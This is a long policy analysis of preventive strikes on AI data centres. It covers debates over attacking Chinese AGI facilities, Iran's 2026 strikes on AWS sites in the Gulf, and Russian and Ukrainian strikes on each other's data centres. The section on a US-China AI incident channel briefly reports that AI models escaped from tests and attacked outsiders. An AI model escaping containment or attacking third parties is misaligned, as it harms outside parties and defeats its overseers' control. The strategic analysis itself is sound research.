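Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists. American companies lead China by months, but he thinks China could make a surprise breakthrough and get to AGI first, or come close. In that case, he thinks Washington should consider diplomacy, spying, cyber operations and, as a last resort, military strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. The strikes could be preventive, coming before China had finished building AGI. At an online event on 3 September, he said that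 agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

Stokes says cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", while missiles and bombs would be "the most dangerous" option, according to quotations in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. He asks officials to study whether strikes would ever be feasible and to weigh the risk of a general war. The headline wrongly implies that he recommends bombing China.

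Other parts of his report weaken the case for strikes. Stokes argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because it would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost, and might fail. He says that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley, and might never. He also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese AGI. If the United States could do that quickly, it would have much less to gain from bombing.

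Planning is useful even for an option that a government will probably reject. Officials who have already studied the likely consequences of a strike may be less tempted by one during a crisis. However, other countries can't tell whether a plan is meant as a warning or as preparation, and they may assume the worst.

The American response was critical. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington non-profit, said that striking data centres because of how China might use them in future would be "the height of recklessness". TechRadar asked how anyone would verify that China had AGI, and whether the same argument would allow China to bomb American data centres. The second objection is hard to answer, because the United States has the lead and a rule allowing attacks on a rival close to AGI would currently give China the better excuse.

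Global Times' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* described talk of armed force against civilian infrastructure as "indistinguishable from terrorism". Global Times belongs to the Chinese Communist Party's main newspaper group. It noted that China and the United States are nuclear powers, and said that what advocating such strikes would mean "needs no elaboration". It also noted that CNAS co-founder Kurt Campbell later ran Asia policy at the White House, and warned that the idea could likewise move from the think tank into official policy.

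An article on the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), objected that a technology nobody has built yet was becoming an excuse to attack Chinese civilian infrastructure. It argued that this pushes technological competition towards a shooting war.

These articles are commentary and don't show how the Chinese government would respond to an attack, but they suggest that Chinese readers will not see proposals like this as purely academic. Global Times warns that a country could label any foreign supercomputer, chip factory or power grid a strategic threat, and it calls for more international cooperation on AI. A Chinese official who took the threat seriously might want to move important computing to better-protected sites and reveal less about it. American intelligence would then find it harder to tell whether China was close to AGI, which is what Washington would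 most need to know before deciding on a strike.

China seems unlikely to attack over AGI soon. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Stokes's assessment is similar, and Delaney sees Chinese scepticism about today's language models. A government that does not expect AGI to decide the balance of power has little reason to risk a war over it, although a few impressive American results could change its mind.

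### Riding out the race

If the expectation of an overwhelming advantage makes attacks more likely, a government can try to make that expectation less plausible. Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published through RAND in April 2026, is based on this idea. They think an all-out race is dangerous because each side expects the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They want the United States to avoid disaster however AGI develops, and to keep as many options open as possible once it exists.

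A more resilient AI industry would leave a rival little to gain by attacking it, and defences against new AI-enabled weapons would keep the United States safe even if it came second in AI. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the developments that made the Cold War more stable. Missile submarines are a good example, because a country whose submarines can survive a surprise attack does not have to strike first out of fear.

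Mueller had already compared ways to avert an attack on an AGI programme in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). A state can protect its programme by hardening, hiding or duplicating it. It can threaten to retaliate, though this works poorly against covert sabotage if nobody can prove who was responsible. It can also give the rival a reason to prefer peace, for instance by being open about its programme or sharing the technology. Tan's calculation suggests how much it might have to share.

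Rideout relies mostly on protection. This should help against a rival that hopes to gain power by attacking, but it would do little to reassure one that fears an American company will lose control of its AI. Rideout leaves that risk largely to other policies.

Slowing the race may not make an attack less likely. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, because states could misjudge each other throughout it. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, replies that speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security, which could lead to accidents, misuse or war.

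Kreps's argument depends heavily on openness. If a race were fast and secret, leaders would still be guessing about their rivals and would have less time to correct a mistake. Companies in a close race have strong reasons to keep their methods secret, so a race that is both fast and open may be hard to achieve.

### What might hold an attacker back

Nuclear weapons are the strongest reason for the United States and China not to attack each other. Fearon argues in the collection that AGI will not change this. A state trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons at once or stop those that survived, and it could never test the plan under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its command systems off computer networks and find other ways to deliver a warhead.

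If Fearon is right, a country that comes second in the race can still protect itself from invasion, so it would have much less reason to launch a preventive attack. Tan's winner would not take everything. Fearon is more worried that AGI will help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

Leaders may not share his confidence. Mueller notes that they will act on what they believe, even if a disarming strike is technically impossible. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of such a strike could make a state quick to use its weapons in a crisis. They also describe how AI could contribute to a war that started over something else. Commanders might rely on automated advice that leaves them less time to think. Each side might overestimate its own strength because AI is hard to count and compare. A state might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had compromised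 its systems.

Nuclear weapons deter sabotage much less than they deter missile strikes, because sabotage is too small a provocation for a nuclear response. Political scientists call a version of this problem the stability-instability paradox, in which states feel safe enough from nuclear war to take more risks short of it. Sabotage is therefore more likely than a missile strike, but repeated sabotage could lead to one.

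Both the United States and China would lose trade in a war, which would interrupt China's exports and the supply of Taiwanese chips that American AI companies depend on. In autumn 2025 the two governments backed down from a dispute over blacklists and rare earths within weeks because each could hurt the other's industries.

But dependence does not always prevent war. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that trade restrains a country only as long as it expects the trade to continue, and that a country which expects to lose vital supplies may fight to secure them. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American embargo cut off most of its oil.

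American chip controls may be weakening this restraint, because China has less to lose from a war if it is already cut off from Nvidia's best chips. It might also resent the advantage those chips give American companies. Few people think China would go to war over chips alone, since it depends on foreign markets for much else and can still get some chips through smugglers and licences. Still, each new restriction slightly reduces what China would lose by damaging the chip supply that the United States relies on.

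The United States and China have also started to talk about AI. CNAS notes that Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Axios reported that on 25 September, after another summit, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day. The two sides planned to hold their next exchange by November.

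A channel like this would be most useful after an accident. TechRadar points out that American companies' models have repeatedly escaped from tests and attacked outsiders. If one of them broke into a Chinese AI company, officials in Beijing might reasonably take it for American sabotage. The United States could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help the company stop the intrusion. China could do the same if one of its models attacked an American company.

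China would still have to answer the call and believe the explanation. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China refused the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence ministers. A government that had carried out sabotage could also use the channel to claim that it was an accident. To check that claim, the victim would probably need technical records from the company whose model was involved, and the company might not want to give them to a foreign government.

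## Iran's strikes on data centres in the Gulf, 2026

Iran appears to have been the first state to physically attack a big cloud company's data centres, according to The Stack, a technology news site. It did so during a war that had not started over AI. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf states that host American forces. By 2 March drones had damaged three data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the Amazon division that rents out computers and storage over the internet.

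### The first strikes

AWS disclosed the attacks in stages. It first described a local power problem, as Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* recounts. It then said that "objects" had hit one of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) on the afternoon of 1 March, causing sparks and a fire. Firefighters shut off the power, including the generators, according to 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. About 36 hours after the first hit, AWS said that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another had come down close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it (W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes* (2026)), but did not say who had sent the drones.

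The drones damaged the buildings and interrupted their power, and water used to fight the fires did further damage, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). The guards, fences and alarms at data centres are meant for intruders and are no use against drones.

AWS divides its cloud into 39 geographic regions, including the UAE and Bahrain. Each region has at least three availability zones, and each zone has one or more data centres. The zones are some distance apart but within 100 kilometres of each other. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE. AWS listed 25 services as interrupted and another 34 as affected, according to heise online's *Two AWS data centers directly hit by drones*. The impaired services included basic ones for renting computers, storing files and running databases, according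 to *AWS Drone Strikes Damage UAE and Bahrain Facilities, Disrupt Key Services* from Rallies, a news feed for investors. Many other programs depend on these services.

Some banks in the region had trouble operating. But AP notes that the disruption stayed fairly local, whereas faulty software at AWS has sometimes caused outages around the world.

### Did Iran choose these sites?

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the force that runs its missile programme, said they had targeted data centres that support "the enemy's" military and intelligence operations, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) also treats the strikes as deliberate, and argues that Washington made investment in these data centres a test of its partners' loyalty, then also used the data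 centres for military purposes. Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, a think tank that generally opposes American military intervention.

The Guards' statement is weak evidence of intent by itself, because a force that hits something valuable by accident has good reason to say it did so deliberately. Iran fired hundreds of missiles and drones at its neighbours, and some must have landed off target. The drone in Bahrain fell near the Amazon site, so it may have been aimed at the site and missed, or aimed at something else.

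In the UAE, though, Iran probably chose the two facilities it hit rather than striking them by accident. Within about a day, two drones directly hit two Amazon facilities in zones that the company had deliberately placed apart. Whether the strikes were lawful depends partly on whether Iran was right about the facilities' military use, and the Guards' statement did not identify any military system that ran there.

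### Bahrain in April and July

After the first strikes, Iran began to threaten companies by name. On 31 March the Guards said they would attack 18 technology companies in the Middle East, starting the next day. The list included Microsoft, Google, Apple, Nvidia and Oracle, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Iran strikes Batelco headquarters in Bahrain*. It also included G42, an Emirati AI company, although most reports described the listed companies as American. MEA Tech Watch says Amazon was on the list, but TechChannel News' *Iran strike damages AWS facility in Bahrain* says posts of the list did not mention it.

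Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed that an Iranian attack on 1 April started a fire at a company's premises, but did not name the company. It reported no injuries. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that the attack had damaged Amazon's cloud operations (Pattanaik, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026). The building was the headquarters of Batelco, Bahrain's leading telecoms company, which manages AWS systems there (Business Today, *Iran strike damages Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*, 2026). Iran may therefore have wanted to hit the country's telecoms as much as Amazon.

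The next day, the Guards claimed to have hit Amazon in Bahrain and an Oracle data centre in Dubai. They called this a response to "the killing of Iranians", according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). Amazon later said it had lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, which supports the first claim. The Oracle claim is much weaker, because bne IntelliNews cites only the Guards for it.

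A ceasefire took effect on 7 April. The two sides reached a preliminary peace deal in June, but it soon broke down over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz (Rzeczpospolita, *Grozi nam „największy kryzys stulecia”. Poważne ostrzeżenie, „ucierpi każda rodzina*). On 21 July the Guards said several cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Neither Amazon nor Bahrain commented at first, and nobody could independently verify the claim (Altawell, 2026, *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*). This time the Guards said the attack was retaliation for American airstrikes on a nuclear power plant that Iran was building at Darkhovin (AzerNEWS, *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*).

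Even if the July claim is true, Amazon's customers probably lost little from that attack, because the whole Bahrain region had been offline since April. Missiles could still have destroyed machines from which Amazon hoped to recover data, but in September Amazon attributed the data loss to the damage done in March and April.

The Guards had explained the earlier strikes by saying the data centres helped the enemy's armed forces. In July they instead cited an American attack on an Iranian power plant. That reason would make Amazon a target for retaliation whether or not its computers did military work.

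### Why spare capacity did not save everyone

On 15 September AWS said that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region, or to data and resources that customers had kept only in one of its three Emirati zones, the one where the first fire had broken out. AWS had "exhausted every option" for recovering what customers in Bahrain had not moved in time, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS promised an update within months on restoring service in the UAE, and one on Bahrain in early 2027.

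Many customers had paid for protection against this sort of loss, or thought they had. They can keep copies in several availability zones, so that another zone can take over if one fails. If three zones each use 60% of their capacity and one fails, the other two can share its work and run at 90%. If two fail, the last one would need 180% of its capacity, so much of the work has to stop. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told AP in March that losing several data centres could leave too little capacity for all the work.

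The system is designed mainly for accidents, which seldom hit two distant buildings at once. If each zone had a 1% chance of a disastrous accident in any year, and the accidents were unrelated, a region with three zones would lose two or more in the same year about once in 3,400 years. This calculation doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker can choose to hit a second zone after the first. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand".

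The customers who recovered had copies further away or moved their work in time. In Bahrain they had about a month to move. AWS began recommending it after losing the first zone in March, and most customers had left before the second failed. Many were already running their applications from other parts of the world when Amazon published its statement *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* during that period. Others later rebuilt their systems elsewhere from backups. If Iran had hit both Bahraini zones on the same day, far more customers might have lost data permanently.

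Some customers may have had legal reasons to stay. Gulf states require companies to store sensitive data inside the country, which makes it harder to move the data to safety during a war, according to Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran*, a Vietnamese summary of a later Responsible Statecraft article. Frederic Schneider of the Middle East Council on Global Affairs suggests that these states should keep copies of critical data outside the Middle East while retaining legal control over them. The law would have to change to allow this, but keeping copies abroad would probably cost much less than building a bunker.

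### The threat to Stargate UAE

In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named a much more important AI site, Stargate UAE, the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and other partners. The video showed a map of the site's supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight". The location was not public at the time, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it was near an air base that hosts American troops (*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Iran had already attacked the base during the war.

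Iranian officials renewed the threats in the autumn. In October Mohsen Rezaei, who had become secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council in August, warned that data centres and undersea cables would be targets if the fighting resumed. Two senior Iranian security officials then said that Tehran had drawn up detailed plans to attack the cables, according to Reuters' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026). In late November Rezaei told CNN, "The heart of the US economy is now right under our feet" (*Iran’s top security official vows to inflict ‘economic crisis’*). He predicted that strikes on American companies' data centres in the Gulf would cause a crash worse than 1929's and hurt every family in America.

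Rezaei was using such threats to prevent a war, whereas under MAIM states would use them to prevent dangerous AI. When he spoke, Iran was under an American naval blockade, with record inflation and a currency crisis, and it needed a way to make Washington expect heavy losses from another war. It is hard to tell whether the threat has worked. The United States has not resumed the full bombing campaign, but it has continued what it calls limited or defensive strikes.

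### Would it wreck the American economy?

About half a dozen analysts told CNN they expected large and sustained strikes on data centres in the Gulf to seriously harm Gulf economies but not the American one, according to Știrile ProTV's *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*, a Romanian report of CNN's analysis. Jonathan Hjembo of TeleGeography, a telecoms research company, said that only 3% of the world's commercial data centres are in the Middle East. Masha Kotkin of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington thought the Gulf states would suffer most, because they would lose their reputation as safe places to invest.

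Rezaei's claim also looks implausible compared with what American companies spend. The first phase of the Emirati campus costs $30 billion. If the largest technology companies spend about $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, as the IEA's forecast implies, destroying that phase completely would cause a loss equal to about 4% of one year's spending. The Iranian state media report *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (Press TV, 2026) gives a far larger figure in its headline for what is at risk. But at Epoch AI's typical cost of $44 billion per gigawatt, $2 trillion would pay for about 45 gigawatts of data centres, nine times the planned capacity of the Emirati campus, so the figure must either cover more than AI data centres or be wildly exaggerated.

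Besides destroying buildings, strikes could hurt the United States by lowering share prices, since AI has driven much of their growth. Gulf News' *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* accepts that attacks could frighten investors and depress technology shares, but finds no evidence for a crisis on the scale of 1929. A fall in share prices seems quite possible if strikes coincided with a new oil shock, though it would then be hard to say how much of the fall was due to the attacks on data centres.

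The threat to undersea cables is similar. Six cable systems pass through the Strait of Hormuz, carrying less than 1% of the world's international bandwidth, according to TeleGeography. In 2024 a ship hit by Yemen's Houthi rebels dragged its anchor through three of the 14 cables in the Red Sea. Repairs took months, but the other 11 cables kept working. The Gulf states can also route data over land or from coasts outside the Gulf. However, Verineia Codrean of the consultancy EUROATLAS warned that coordinated disruptions could overwhelm these routes and seriously affect finance and communications.

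### New plans and higher costs

The UAE had planned a single campus of 26 square kilometres. Officials started to reconsider soon after the first attacks, and the project will now probably become a network of data centres across the country, four people told Reuters. The first phase, with one gigawatt of capacity, should go ahead on its original site with added protection. For the rest, officials are considering underground halls, and possibly sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as military data. Other likely measures include drone and missile interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling systems.

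G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Reuters could not establish how close the UAE was to a final plan, or how much the changes would add to cost and construction time. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right about how slow underground construction is, any buried part could be years late. But they had hypersonic missiles in mind, and concrete and interceptors should work better against drones, which are slower and carry less explosive.

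Stargate UAE should be easier to disperse than a project that trains the largest models. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has said it will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Several smaller sites can provide that access nearly as well as one big one. A company training a leading model across the same sites would need very fast connections between them, and could still lose time whenever a site failed.

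Private companies have become more cautious too. OpenAI had not signed its lease, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. This leaves OpenAI freer to withdraw if the war resumes, though it doesn't show that the company intends to, and OpenAI told Reuters that it was making "good progress" with the UAE. The Council on Foreign Relations article says that customers may reasonably demand assurances against another attack, and that Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle cannot provide them. It also reports that insurance for such sites has become more expensive.

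Some of this cost was foreseeable. In June 2025, after the first American bombing of Iran, the former deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger criticised plans to build America's largest data centres within easy range of Iranian drones and missiles. He proposed that American companies building in the region pay $3 billion a year towards defending it, according to Parkiet's *Iran burzy amerykańskie marzenia o AI w Zatoce Perskiej* (2025). Each year's payment would equal a tenth of the cost of Stargate UAE's first phase, although several companies would share it. The White House replied that President Trump was fully committed to the deals.

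Higher insurance and security costs could push some companies towards Singapore or India, according to Tiền Phong. Schneider thinks the Gulf will find it harder to become a global technology centre but could still become a regional one. Natasha Ahmed of the Atlantic Council expects the Gulf's sovereign wealth funds to keep attracting the leading technology companies despite the danger.

### An attack on AI, or on an American partner?

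The strikes of March and April were mainly attacks on ordinary cloud services in countries that host American forces. They disrupted services that banks and other businesses use every day. They did almost nothing to delay American AI, since no AI developer appears to have lost a training run and the leading American models don't depend on data centres in Bahrain. Iran's stated reasons for the strikes also had nothing to do with stopping anyone from building powerful AI.

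Iran's later threats focused more on AI. Iran named Nvidia and G42 in March and Stargate UAE in April, and by November Rezaei referred specifically to data centres that American companies were building for AI. He presumably chose them because so much American money and prestige depends on AI. Most of the models and war games about preventive attack leave out this motive.

The UAE's own AI programme has suffered more than America's. The UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia's chips and other American technology. That agreement made the UAE a more attractive target for Iran, and the UAE can't easily reverse it because, as Ahmed notes, the Gulf's computing still runs mainly on American technology. The UAE also has to build its data centres within range of Iran or pay for computing power in another country, whereas the United States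 can build at home.

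## Russian and Ukrainian strikes on each other's data centres, autumn 2026

Russia began a campaign against Ukraine's data centres almost seven months after Iran first hit Amazon's. On 23 September 2026 a Russian attack damaged a data centre in Kyiv and disrupted internet access for around 100,000 households, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow*. By 8 October Russia had damaged or destroyed data centres belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026).

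Russia's Defence Ministry gave military reasons for the strikes, usually that a site processed intelligence or supplied Ukraine's armed forces with fast internet. The Russian technology site CNews repeats these claims without independent confirmation in *Поражен крупный центр обработки данных ВСУ* (2026). But the ministry also called the strikes "a forced digital detox", which sounds more like mockery of ordinary internet users. Tetiana Trach of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia was looking for new ways to apply pressure because its 2026 offensives had failed. She sees the strikes as part of a wider effort to damage Ukraine's economy and make civilian life harder.

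Ukraine responded on 8 October, 15 days after the Kyiv attack, and hit five sites in 11 days. The dates below come from the Associated Press report *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (Fortune, 2026).

| Date | Site | What the owner said |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Yandex, Sasovo | A fire; the whole site shut down |
| 9 October | Yandex, Kaluga | Several modules knocked out |
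| 11 October | Yandex, Vladimir | The site stopped working |
| 14 October | Sberbank, Balakovo | Attack confirmed; all services normal |
| 18 October | VK, near St Petersburg | Attack confirmed; services working |

Drones also targeted a data centre of Russia's tax service that month, according to *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Send Russian Companies Searching for Data Centers Abroad*, a report from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media.

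On 22 November Russia's Defence Ministry claimed a hit on the server rooms of another Ukrainian data centre, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Oil Refining Facilities Deep Inside Ukraine With Geran Drones* (2026). On 2 December Russian drones struck a data centre in Dnipro that the ministry said the Ukrainian army used to process intelligence and satellite images. CNews could not report how badly it was damaged.

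### Who lost service

Yandex provides Russians with search, maps, email, taxis, payments and an AI assistant, and its cloud hosts more than 50,000 businesses. On the afternoon of 8 October, several banking services, the Russian Railways website and many online shops became unreachable, especially in Moscow and St Petersburg. UA.News' *Three Data Centers in One Week* (2026) reports that more than 80 Yandex Cloud services had problems after the third strike. Commercial courts reportedly postponed hearings because they could not reach their databases, and the Digital Economic Security Lab says the outages also affected glucose monitors.

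The Digital Economic Security Lab reports that taxi and food delivery apps also failed outside Russia, in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan, and that Armenia, Belarus and Serbia had similar problems. Some foreign public institutions may also have lost access to their email, files and calendars. In 2025 about 11% of public-sector internet domains in Tajikistan and 7% in Kazakhstan appeared to use Yandex for email, which Yandex bundles with an office suite.

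Russia had many other data centres, but much of their capacity could not take over the lost work. The three Yandex sites held about 11% of the country's capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Russia's grid operator counts 4.2 gigawatts of data centres, but a large share of that is cryptocurrency mining, which can't run the computer systems of a bank or a shop. Yandex still moved some work to rival Russian cloud providers.

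Yandex had run drills for the loss of one of its six data centres, but it lost the use of two and part of a third within four days. If six equal sites share the work, losing one adds 20% to the load on each of the others, and losing three doubles it. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had the same problem in March, when Iran hit two zones that Amazon had expected to fail only one at a time.

By 11 November Yandex had restored most of its services, but the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that full repairs to the buildings could take up to six months. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the company could not recover 2.84% of its cloud customers' data, which it blamed on damaged equipment and on customers who had kept no backups on its platform. Immediately after the second strike, Yandex had added a clause to its user agreement disclaiming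 liability for outages caused by drones or shelling, according to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*.

### Sberbank's account and Yandex's

Sberbank confirmed the attack on Balakovo the same day and said all its systems were operating "normally and without disruption", according to KSL. Some Russian commentators concluded that the state-controlled bank protects its sites better than Yandex does. The military blogger Alexander Kots called it a great example of what an owner can do to protect its assets.

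The comparison is unfair to Yandex because Balakovo was still under construction. Its supercomputer, which Russian state media had described as the country's biggest, was not due to start work until 2027. A fire there could have destroyed a lot of equipment without any customer noticing. Sberbank's statement is therefore probably true, but it is not evidence of the condition of the building or its contents. Sberbank's most advanced working supercomputer is in Moscow.

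Millions of people could see that something was wrong at Yandex, so the company could hardly have denied it. Within days it reported the fire, the two halted sites and the broken modules, and it later disclosed the share of data it had lost. VK, which runs Russia's biggest social network, said its services were working, while users reported disruptions to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages.

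All three companies had a reason to understate the damage, because a decree President Putin issued in August lets the state take over the running of poorly protected facilities.

### Was Russian AI the target?

Two of the Yandex sites housed the company's three supercomputers, which train its AI models. Chervonenkis and Lyapunov were in Sasovo, and Galushkin was in Vladimir. For more than two weeks nobody outside Yandex knew whether the supercomputers had survived, and most predictions about the strikes' effect on Russian AI date from that period. The Council on Foreign Relations article predicted a setback because sanctions would make it hard for Russia to replace the machines' Nvidia A100 chips. Mikhail Klimarev, the IT expert who had described how Russia imports chips, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia "far behind in the AI race".

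On 26 October Yandex said that all three of its supercomputers were undamaged, that it had removed them from the sites and was installing them elsewhere, and that they would continue to train language models (Meduza, *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site*, 2026). This was its first comment on them since the attacks (The Moscow Times, *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says*, 2026).

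Yandex's claim is plausible, but no one has independently confirmed it, and the company has obvious reasons to reassure investors and the Kremlin. The Sasovo site held tens of thousands of servers, so a fire could do a lot of damage without reaching the supercomputers. Yandex also admitted two weeks later that it had lost customers' data, which it would presumably have preferred to hide. A restart would be better evidence, but Yandex gave no date for one.

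If Yandex is telling the truth, the strikes set Russian AI back much less than early predictions suggested. Yandex still lost at least some weeks of training while it moved the machines. An executive quoted in CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА* (2026) said some of the company's ordinary servers answer users' requests by day and train models at night, when there is less traffic. With fewer servers left to handle the daytime load, Yandex probably also had less capacity to spare for training. Outside developers temporarily had trouble using YandexGPT, the company's language model, in their applications.

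Yandex's three supercomputers ranked 19th, 36th and 40th in the world in November 2021, but by June 2026 they had fallen to 101st, 134th and 161st. According to specifications Yandex published in 2021, they contain about 3,800 Nvidia A100 chips, which together are roughly as fast as 1,200 of Nvidia's newer H100s. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 13 times as many H100s. Losing the supercomputers would have hurt Yandex badly because it could not easily buy more, but it would have made almost no difference to the world's supply of computing power.

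The larger loss might be at Balakovo. Sberbank has not said whether the strike there destroyed equipment meant for the new supercomputer or only damaged the walls. If it destroyed equipment, Sberbank might have to negotiate for the chips again; otherwise the delay could be short.

Ukrainian officials presented the strikes as retaliation, not as an attack on AI. President Zelensky said on 8 October that Russia was still striking Ukraine's data centres and that Ukraine had responded in kind, according to Meduza. A senior official familiar with the operation told Politico that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that "both sides can play in this game" (translation on Fakti.bg). Politico also reported that the strikes were meant to disrupt military planning and communications.

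Most of the targets fit this explanation. Neither Kaluga nor the VK site is known to have housed an AI supercomputer, but disabling them could disrupt services that millions of Russians use. Sasovo and Vladimir were among Yandex's main data centres, so Ukraine had reason to hit them whether or not it cared about their supercomputers.

The strike on Balakovo is harder to explain as an attempt to disrupt daily life, because the data centre was not yet serving anyone. Reuters said the strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions, and Balakovo is the best evidence for that. But it was also Russia's biggest data centre and belonged to the country's biggest bank, and Ukraine might have attacked it for those reasons alone.

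Ukraine could also have had a military interest in Russian AI. Samuel Bendett, an expert on Russian military technology, told The Kyiv Independent that Russia had recently announced plans to give developers data from drone attacks to train their systems. He said Russia's military AI programmes have traditionally been separate from commercial ones but share some of the same computing resources, chips and specialists. Bendett thought this dependence "could be quite substantial", but he did not report any damage to military AI.

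### The bots

After the strikes, users of the social network X said that automated accounts spreading pro-Russian and pro-Trump messages had gone quiet. Zelensky said that social networks had become less "toxic". Independent researchers have found no evidence that the strikes disrupted Russian disinformation campaigns, according to Fakti.bg.

Some of the confusion comes from the word "bot", which can mean a fake account that posts propaganda or any program that visits websites automatically. Cloudflare, an American company that handles traffic for many websites, examined two Yandex networks. Nearly all the traffic that disappeared from the search engine's network came from programs that index web pages, according to 24 Chasa's *Яндекс" загубила безвъзвратно 3% от облачните си данни след атаките*. Some of the automated traffic from Yandex's cloud looked more hostile, including scans for security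 flaws. But Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* reports that, by Cloudflare's account, the bot traffic moved to other hosts.

The strikes may have taken some propaganda operations offline for a few days, but a lasting effect seems unlikely. These operations need far less computing power than a search engine, and their operators can rent servers in almost any country.

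### An informal limit, and what followed

A Russian pro-war blogger known as Art Jockey wrote that both countries had informally treated data centres as off limits until Moscow attacked them. "It's not that no one had thought of attacking data centers before," the blogger wrote. "Putin simply decided to make the first move now". This is one anonymous writer's opinion, and the limit was never absolute. Microsoft reported in 2022 that Russia had targeted a Ukrainian government data centre with a cruise missile early in the invasion. Still, Ukraine probably saw some reason for restraint, since it left Yandex alone for four and a half years, although it may have lacked enough long-range drones for much of that time.

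Ukraine retaliated quickly. Its retaliation was easy to understand because it hit the same kind of target Russia had hit, and Zelensky explained it on the day of the first strike. Nobody had to work out who was responsible or whether a fault was an accident, which would have been the main difficulty with covert sabotage.

But the retaliation did not stop Russia, which was still attacking data centres in December. It may have reduced the number of attacks, but the reports are too patchy to tell. Outside pressure did not help much either. President Trump called on both countries to stop attacking energy infrastructure because he blamed Ukraine's refinery strikes for high fuel prices, but strikes on data centres had no comparable effect on American voters.

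Russia also struck first, although it was more vulnerable to such strikes. Serhiy Petrenko, a former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business, estimates that about 80% of Russia's data centres are in and around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. Strikes on three sites were enough to cause widespread outages in Russia. According to Bendett, Russia would have to strike a hundred different sites continuously to knock out Ukraine's internet.

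Experts disagree about why this did not deter Moscow. Bendett believes the Russians "didn't think it would get that far, that fast". If so, a clear Ukrainian warning might have deterred them. Trach thinks Russia saw the risk and accepted it, in which case a warning would probably have changed nothing. Russia's later behaviour supports Trach's view, because by November it had seen the damage at Yandex and continued anyway. But it may have assumed by then that Ukraine would keep attacking whatever Russia did.

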